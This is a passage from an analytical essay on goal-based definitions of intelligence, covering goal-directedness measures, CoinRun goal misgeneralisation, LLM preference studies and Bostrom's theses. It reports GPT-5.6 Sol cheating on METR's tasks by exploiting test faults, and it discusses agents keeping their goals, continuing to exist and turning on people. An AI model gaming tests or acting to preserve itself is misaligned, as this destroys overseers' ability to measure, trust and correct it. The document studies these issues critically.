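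MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also started from Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but they measured a degree of goal-directedness, not a probability. They ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. An agent can have a goal without being good at achieving it, so they consider every level of success. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would produce it, to avoid adding other assumptions. They then base the score on whichever of these best predicts the system's actual behaviour.

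In their example, a mouse has cheese either on its left or on its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is therefore that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this gives to the mouse's actual choices is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

For random guessing, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions, and one that moved at random would score 0.

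A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, and they mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two mice. This differs from universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter would give the mouse that ran away no credit for never getting any cheese.

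The measure has some sensible properties. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so a football fan shouting at the television isn't goal-directed towards the result of the match. Multiplying the value of the cheese by ten doesn't change the score. If researchers don't know the goal, they can specify a range of possible goals and use the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. But they still have to choose the range. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for getting cheese and 0.69 for being on the left. If the range includes enough strange goals, almost any regular behaviour will serve one of them.

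The measure also covers only half of Sutton's test. Sutton compared understanding a system by its outcomes with understanding it by its mechanisms, whereas MacDermott and colleagues compare predicting its behavior from a goal with guessing at random. A thermostat that always responds correctly to the cold would get the highest possible score, even when scored by a repairman who could predict its behavior equally well from the wiring. Orseau and colleagues include the mechanical alternative, so they come closer to what Sutton meant. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because its goal-based and mechanical descriptions are about equally simple.

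### Goal-directedness in language models

A student who gets a poor mark may lack ability or may not have tried. The same goes for a machine, and neither of these measures distinguishes the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore defined goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They calculate it as

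(actual result − result of acting at random) ÷ (result of fully using its capabilities − result of acting at random)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random would make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm, but it builds one of 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that was worse at measuring, and could achieve only 16 cm, would score 1 for the same tower.

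Everitt and colleagues used a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Measurements were inaccurate, typically by about 10%, but a model could repeat them as often as it liked. There were four main tasks:

- building the tallest two-block tower, which requires careful measurement;
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, which requires thought;
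- actually building the two equal towers, when 20% of actions went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared;
- doing all of this without knowing the heights beforehand.

They also tested each component skill separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They used these results to simulate how well a model would do on a main task if it used its skills fully. In March and April 2025, they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and each number of blocks.

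Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measurement, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

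More capable models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but scored very high on goal-directedness, because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed.

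Some of this follows from the formula, which divides by capability. A more informative result is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order should have changed more if the scores had reflected only the quirks of each task. Two other tests of persistence gave similar rankings, with some exceptions. In one, a tower of blocks kept falling, and the model could rebuild it or give up.

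Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it didn't do as well as its abilities allowed.

I am less sure that all the missing performance was due to lack of effort. Combining several skills may be a skill in itself, and a model that lacked it would look unmotivated on this measure. Everitt and colleagues recognised this problem, checked the logs, and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the task. They also found that conversation length didn't explain the drop. But they had to nudge the models to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best, so planning ability may still have played some part.

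The models may also have been pursuing something else. Developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, and a model that measures each block only once could be quite good at that. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its instructions. (How training can instil a different goal is a separate matter.)

Too much goal-directedness can be a fault as well. *Just Do It!?* (2025) examines "blind goal-directedness" in agents that operate computers. Its automated judge separately assesses whether an agent showed such undesired intentions and whether it fully carried them out. If researchers recorded only what agents completed, an agent that tried to do something harmful but couldn't find the right button would look safe.

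These tests matter for goal-based definitions because McCarthy wrote about the *ability* to achieve goals, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the rewards an agent collects. A lazy expert and a hard-working beginner could get the same total. That total may be all that matters to a buyer who will use the system as it is, but a researcher trying to improve the system needs to know which of the two she has, because the expert needs better motivation and the beginner needs better skills.

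### Looking inside after all

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, added that an agent may fail to achieve a goal it does have because it is mistaken about where things are. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square in grids between 7 and 15 cells wide, with the whole grid shown to it as text. The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

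In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its mistaken moves in these grids were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. An observer who saw only those runs might reasonably conclude that the model's goal was to get keys.

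Arghal and colleagues also trained a separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The probe identified the contents of about 70% of cells correctly. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, on average 57.9% would have been right in the reconstructed one. They concluded that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

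That conclusion is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would fit even an unrelated map by chance. The share fell to 37.4% in the most maze-like grids, where usually only one direction is good. The researchers also failed to change the model's behaviour reliably by altering its internal activity at single points, so they haven't shown that the model was using the map the probe found.

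Arghal and colleagues' method is still a useful correction to Sutton, who treated outcomes and mechanisms as alternatives. They studied the mechanism to find out which outcome the model was pursuing. Similarly, a repairman working on a thermostat's mechanism needs to know what the thermostat is for.

### Can a reward express every goal?

Sutton's test helps an observer decide whether a system has a goal, but someone building a system has to give it one. For that, Sutton relied on what he called the reward hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives from outside. A thermostat's goal, for example, could be to maximise a reward that falls by one point for every degree between the temperature and 20 degrees.

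In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton connected this closely to McCarthy's definition. He said that reward is the modern way to formulate a goal, so a system with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". He contrasted such a system with a thermostat, which is given instructions, whereas a reward maximiser has to work out for itself what to do. With the reward just described, it might discover that closing the curtains helps.

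In the interview, Sutton defended *Reward Is Enough*, a paper he wrote with David Silver and others, which argues that maximising reward could be enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. He said that reward was enough to specify the problem and that the paper wasn't about how to solve it. A lecture at McGill University based on the paper suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. The two titles are equivalent only if the reward hypothesis is true.

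Whether Sutton's account is true depends partly on what the reward can take into account. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the agent's present situation and action. Suppose a robot has to paint two shutters, and the owner doesn't mind whether they are green or blue as long as they match. If the robot is rewarded for each shutter's colour regardless of the other's, the two matching pairs can't both earn more than the two mismatched ones.

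- Both green earns the reward for left green plus the reward for right green.
- Both blue earns left blue plus right blue.
- The two mismatched pairs earn left green plus right blue, and left blue plus right green.

No choice of rewards can make both matching pairs better than both mismatched pairs, because both sets contain the same four rewards and so have the same total. If each matching pair earns 10 points, the mismatched pairs earn 20 between them, so at least one earns 10 or more.

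If the owner rewarded only green, she would normally get two green shutters. But if there were only enough green paint for one, the robot would paint the other blue, which she didn't want. She could prevent this by making the reward for the second shutter depend on the colour of the first. A defender of the hypothesis can fairly say that this only requires a fuller description of the situation, though somebody has to realise beforehand what the description must include.

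In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues asked what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. Four of their conditions are the standard ones for representing preferences by expected utility. Any two prospects must be comparable. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Some gamble between A and C must also be exactly as good as B. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to each of two others must not change which is better. A fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same experience before two possible futures may change how much the difference between them matters, but it must not reverse the preference between them.

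People's goals don't always meet these conditions. The owner of a robot vacuum may want a clean floor but refuse to accept any chance of injuring the cat. This preference breaks the fourth condition. No finite penalty for injuring the cat can express it, because under any finite penalty a small enough risk would be worth taking for a cleaner floor. Someone breaks the first condition if they value both speed and quality and think a fast, mediocre robot is neither better nor worse than a slow, excellent one, nor equally good.

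An engineer can usually handle such cases by choosing an enormous penalty for the cat or an arbitrary exchange rate between speed and quality. This gives the machine a goal that is precise enough to maximise and, for many purposes, close enough to what the owner wanted. But it is a slightly different goal, and the engineer chose it partly because it fits the mathematics. Even if a reward expresses the owner's wishes perfectly, it specifies only what the machine *should* pursue, and a machine trained on it may learn to pursue something else.

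## CoinRun and GPT-5.6 Sol, where success depends on which goal is counted

CoinRun, a simple video game, became a standard example of an agent learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test how well trained agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts on the far left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin on the far right, which gives the only reward.

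In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was somewhere else. It still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

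### One agent, two verdicts

Whether the agent succeeded depends on which goal we count. Suppose a run scores 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

| What happens | Goal: get the coin | Goal: reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is at the end, and the agent gets there | 1 | 1 |
| The coin is elsewhere, and the agent runs past it to the end and never goes back | 0 | 1 |
| The coin is elsewhere, and the agent takes it on the way, which stops the level | 1 | 0 |
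| A monster stops the agent before it gets to either | 0 | 0 |

The two scores always matched during training, so even a perfect record on all 100,000 levels couldn't have shown which goal the agent had learned. The scores can differ once the coin is moved.

By McCarthy's definition, the same agent is very capable if the goal is to reach the end and much less capable if the goal is to get the coin. Both can be true, just as someone can be a good swimmer and a bad cyclist. But nobody can say how intelligent the agent is without choosing a goal, and the definition doesn't help with that choice.

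Legg and Hutter's formula includes both games, one that rewards getting the coin and one that rewards reaching the end, so no one has to choose between the two goals. Their agents also keep learning from rewards, so a good one would notice that reaching the end of the level no longer earned a reward. The CoinRun agent had stopped learning before the test, so Legg and Hutter could fairly describe its failure as a lack of adaptability.

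Their total still doesn't show why an agent failed, which researchers need to know. An agent that runs past the coin and one that collides with a monster both score 0 for getting the coin, but only the second lacks skill. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. They count a low score as goal misgeneralisation only if some goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed rule does. They checked the method on simulated paths through a grid. When they moved the goal and the path led to its old position, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path came from an agent with a goal. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the probability was about 0.07.

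Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was mostly running into coins by accident, and its small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary method for preventing such failures, but this comparison doesn't depend on whether the method works.

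### What had the agent learned?

Even "reach the end" was only a guess about the agent's goal, since it might have been heading for the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going, so "keep moving right" describes its behaviour better.

The training method uses two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming, and the two had learned different things. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference. When the agent could run through the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept running. Assigning this agent a single goal, as goal-based definitions do, is therefore a simplification.

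In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. It had come to treat an instrumental goal, collecting keys, as a final one.

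Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one or brings feedback more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

### Intention, reward and learned goal

A designer's intention, the reward and the goal a system learns can all differ. The robot vacuum that tips out its dust and sweeps it up again scores very well because the reward doesn't match the designer's intention. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned a different goal and scored badly. An engineer needs to know which of these problems a system has, because a better reward would fix the vacuum but not the CoinRun agent.

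More varied training helped the CoinRun agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the agent's failure to get the coin in their own version of the game, but found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could get coins placed anywhere.

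But somebody has to think of the right variation beforehand. Cobbe and colleagues had described the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level", and until someone moved the coin, nobody needed to say whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They count this as goal misgeneralisation only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". The training rewards fit both goals equally well, so the choice is a mistake only because of the designers' intention, which they had never expressed in the reward.

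These experiments support the part of Weinbaum and Veitas's objection that concerns research. People who only ask how well a system achieves a given goal may not ask how it came to pursue a different one, and studying that question led to a practical remedy. Yet the researchers discovered the problem by scoring the agent's success, which is the measure of intelligence under a goal-based definition. They only had to stop assuming that the agent had learned the goal they were scoring.

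### Preferences in language models

The possible sources of a language model's goals are harder to trace, because developers train the model on an enormous amount of text and then adjust it in several other ways. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such models end up with stable preferences. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever option came first.

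A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 25% of sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in fewer than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for numbers, or utilities, that would predict the choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

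P = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has 0, and both variances are 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

The models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because developers train the models on much the same text. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare models trained on different texts. Its evidence that models have consistent preferences is therefore stronger than its evidence about how they acquire them.

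It is also doubtful that these preferences are goals. The evidence is mainly the models' stated preferences, and a film critic can rank 500 films consistently without trying to get any of them made. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This links the preferences to other answers, but not to what a model does when completing a task.

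The most alarming result is Mazeika and colleagues' calculation that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They obtained such rates by fitting a curve, U = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving or having N units of something. If a is small, utility barely changes with N, so a slight preference can produce a huge exchange rate. For example, if a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is ten to one, because 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46. But with the same variances as before, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only about 68% of the time. Such a bias would still be worth correcting, though it is much milder than "ten to one" suggests.

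### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

The choice of goal can also greatly change a current model's measured ability, as it did when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that a system should complete half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system itself works for two hours.

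According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has people do the tasks to find out how long they take, and runs each AI model about eight times on every task. It then fits an S-shaped curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the task's length. We can write the curve as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β says how steeply the chance falls. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, a system has an 80% chance with a half-hour task, 50% with a two-hour task and 20% with an eight-hour task.

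In June, METR (2026) had trouble applying this to Sol because the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
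|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its set of tasks. METR therefore considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

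A model's success rate can depend heavily on how we count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four properly, cheats on four and fails at two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if we discard those runs (four out of six), and 80% if cheating counts as success. We would like to know how many of the tasks the model cheated on could have been solved properly by it, but we can't work that out from any of these percentages.

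The three treatments also suit different purposes. A company that wants working software should prefer METR's usual rule, because a program that passes its tests but doesn't work is useless to the company. A security team may be more interested in the runs where the model cheated, since finding a fault in a test also takes ability. But the highest figure doesn't measure that ability, because its hours are the time people need to do the task properly, and a person might find the fault in twenty minutes.

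The choice affects comparisons between models as well. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, two models from Anthropic. Counting cheating as success would multiply Sol's figure by more than 20. METR itself concluded, from other test results that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

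Someone who favours goal-based definitions can reply that the goal was always to solve the tasks *within the rules*, so the only result that counts is 11.3 hours. That is a good reply, and METR normally scores tasks this way. But the score then combines a model's ability with its tendency to follow the rules. A model that could have solved a task properly but cheated gets the same score as one that could not have started it. Everitt and colleagues had a similar problem in their experiments with blocks, and they dealt with it by measuring the component skills separately.

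Sol's goal is also unclear from the figures. The model may have learned in training to pass tests by any available means, or it may have misjudged what the instructions allowed. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### Other uncertainties and METR's later results

Time horizons have other problems too. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in the statistical fitting, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices about the fitting as models mastered most of its tasks. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the uncertainty in the human completion times. These problems affect the results much less than the decision about whether Sol's cheating counts.

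| Change in the analysis | Effect on the measured horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's correction | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | Up by 28–47% |
| A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |
| Counting Sol's cheating as success instead of failure | Up by a factor of at least 23 |

ErnestScribbler also found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same number doesn't change that rate. But a change in how often models cheat wouldn't cancel out in this way.

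Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. A system can therefore increase its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on the logarithmic scale don't represent equal gains in ability.

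In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

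These tasks have no automatic check for a model to exploit, but success now depends on what METR's staff think is useful. Designing a good evaluation also requires noticing what is worth measuring, which is close to the problem-finding that Weinbaum and Veitas thought goal-based definitions leave out. METR could still test this ability, because its staff could judge a proposal without specifying in advance what it should contain.

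### Agents that choose their own goals

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys research on building autotelic agents, which generate their own goals. In its framework, a goal consists of a compact description of what to achieve and a function that measures progress towards it.

A fully autotelic agent has to learn how to describe goals, which descriptions are valid, which goal to pursue next, and how to tell whether it is succeeding. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic even if it only chooses its next goal. In the simplest such agents, engineers supply everything else.

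Agent57 is a program that learns from rewards. Before each training episode, a mechanism selects how to balance external rewards against internal ones. Agent57's designers didn't call this choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues write that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the mechanism as part of the agent. The program does the same thing either way, so whether a goal is given or self-chosen can depend on where we draw the agent's boundary. Weinbaum and Veitas criticized goal-based definitions for taking this boundary, among other things, for granted.

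*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent example. Its agent uses a small language model and acts in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where it can try to pick up objects, grow plants with water, and use plants to grow herbivores and herbivores to grow carnivores such as lions. In the main experiment it had 25,000 goals to choose from. Only 0.1% involved carnivores, and 80% were impossible because something necessary was missing, so an agent that practised goals at random would waste most of its time.

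MAGELLAN directs practice towards the goals on which the agent's ability is changing fastest. It estimates the agent's current chance of success at each goal and measures learning progress as the size of the difference from its earlier estimate. The figures below are invented.

| Goal | Earlier chance | Present chance | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a lamp | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |
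| Grow a plant | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Grow a rabbit | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Grow a lion without water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The agent ignores the lamp because it has nothing left to learn there, and it ignores the lion because it isn't making progress with it. It returns to the rabbit because it has begun to forget how to grow one. At first it chooses every goal at random, and later one in five, so that it can discover goals it hasn't tried. MAGELLAN makes its estimates with a language model, so practice at one goal also changes its estimates for similar goals.

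After 500,000 episodes, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goals. No other method compared did this without experts first sorting the goals into groups, although a method given such groups learned faster. Gaven and colleagues warn against generalising from a small model in a controlled environment to open-ended learning in the real world.

This agent chooses what to practise, but Gaven and colleagues gave it the list of goals, a success test for each, and the aim of doing well on average across the list. They still gave the agent a goal, but at a higher level, as Goertzel did with his metagoals. In Colas and colleagues' survey, an agent called IMAGINE makes new goals by combining words from goals it has met, and other agents learn their own measure of progress. But their designers still decided what this should achieve, for example by rewarding the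 agents for reaching a wide variety of situations.

If the objection is that *nothing* should be given to an agent, no agent could meet that standard, and neither could a child. Children don't choose to be born curious, but when a child spends an afternoon trying to stack spoons, it would be odd to deny that stacking them was her own idea. A more reasonable demand is that researchers explain how particular goals arise from more general ones. MAGELLAN partly does this, since its estimates explain why the agent turned from plants to rabbits at a certain point, even though both were on a list that people had written.

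Researchers also supply goals when they evaluate such an agent. Colas and colleagues say that evaluation is difficult because nobody knows in advance what the agent will learn to do. One method they describe is to choose some relevant goals, keep them out of training, and test the agent on them afterwards. They concede that this favours whatever the experimenter thinks relevant. They also want people to judge whether the agent's behaviour is interesting, which is a goal too, though a vague one. If an agent really did invent both its goals and its tests of success, people could say it had learned the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did, only by comparing its goal with one of their own.

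## Bostrom's use of a definition that leaves goals open

A definition of intelligence that leaves goals open is useful for some research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to know what a machine far more intelligent than people might try to do. If he had counted wisdom or kindness as part of intelligence, his definition would have partly decided the answer. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) instead uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which a nurse and a poisoner could have equally.

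Bostrom thought that people misjudge artificial minds because they have only met human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had almost identically built brains, though they seem to have had little in common, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He borrowed another example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, and the artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. An artificial mind could be stranger than the insect because it needn't have evolved, and it might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

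### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where you can't infer a point's position on one axis from its position on the other.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding good means to an end, and that skill can serve any end. A route planner can take an ambulance to a hospital or a burglar to an empty house, and a better planner would help them both. Making a system more intelligent in this sense therefore doesn't push it towards one final goal rather than another. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

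The definition matters most in Bostrom's answers to objections. One possible objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and therefore want to do it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, which would rule this out. Bostrom didn't want to depend on Hume, so he added that even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent could have stronger desires, or could be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

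He also discussed a man, imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man may still be an excellent planner, which is all Bostrom meant by "intelligent". Similarly, he argued that even if there were moral facts that moved everyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly without being able to understand them.

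The definition lets Bostrom count moral understanding as a separate faculty, but it doesn't establish that a machine could be very good at planning without that understanding.

Bostrom's justification for choosing this meaning was pragmatic. He wanted to predict what different systems would do, and a system that isn't fully rational or decent may still be very powerful. He also said that the thesis concerns what is possible. It doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

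### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis, which builds on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, is that a few things are useful for achieving nearly any final goal, so most intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis and discussed five such things. The thesis implies that people can predict some of what a very intelligent machine would do, even if it could have almost any final goal.

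| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing to exist | The agent can go on working towards its goal | The agent is software and has copies that will do the work |
| Keeping the same final goal | The agent will pursue today's goal tomorrow only if it still has it | Others will make a deal only with an agent whose goals they trust |
| Becoming more intelligent | The agent will make better decisions | The agent can cheaply get reliable advice |
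| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Developing it costs more than it would bring in |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computers have uses in almost any project | Rivals have already taken everything within reach |

Bostrom uses the definition to connect these goals to intelligence. On this definition, intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, so a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that energy or computers would help it. Whether they would help depends on facts about the world, not on how intelligence is defined.

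Even a modest goal might lead an agent to collect resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it puts the probability that it has done so at 99%. Another inspection might raise that to 99.9%, and one more to 99.99%. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but none is zero, so the machine might go on building better inspection equipment forever. Bostrom added the condition that the inspections don't require the machine to give up anything it values. A machine that also placed a slight value on saving electricity would soon stop. The example is a warning about goals pursued with nothing to weigh against them, and it doesn't show that every goal is dangerous.

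Bostrom concluded from the two theses that a superintelligent machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, could threaten people. It might cooperate with them while that was the best way to get more digits, then turn on them when it wasn't. Because his definition didn't specify a goal, he could look for what machines with different goals would have in common, and so reason about machines whose goals nobody knew. He couldn't have made this comparison using a definition such as Lee's, which fixes the goal as self-replication.

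The drawback is that Bostrom relies heavily on the idea of a final goal without explaining it much. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, apparently never defines it, as the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out. The post takes it to mean whatever an agent fundamentally aims at, and treats everything else the agent does as a means to that end. The CoinRun agent, whose two components had learned different things, may not have had such a goal, and it is less clear how either thesis applies to a system like that.

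### Efficient optimisation

Yudkowsky had defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By optimisation he meant steering the world towards preferred outcomes that would hardly ever come about by chance. Jumbling the parts of a car at random, for example, would almost never produce something that drives. "Cross-domain" requires more than the narrow skills of bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build what the other does, while a person who has watched both can copy either. "Efficient" excludes evolution, which produced both animals but needed an enormous number of live trials. Yudkowsky agreed with Minsky about evolution, for much the same reason.

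Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, used his phrase as their working definition. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser restated it as "optimization power divided by resources used". He liked it because people can measure performance from outside and performance is usually what they care about, such as whether a machine could replace human workers or improve itself without help. The definition also applies equally to insects, people and computers. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky called the definitions in dictionaries and psychology "mere black boxes containing human parts". Presumably he meant that they explain intelligence by abilities such as reasoning, which someone building a machine would need explained too.

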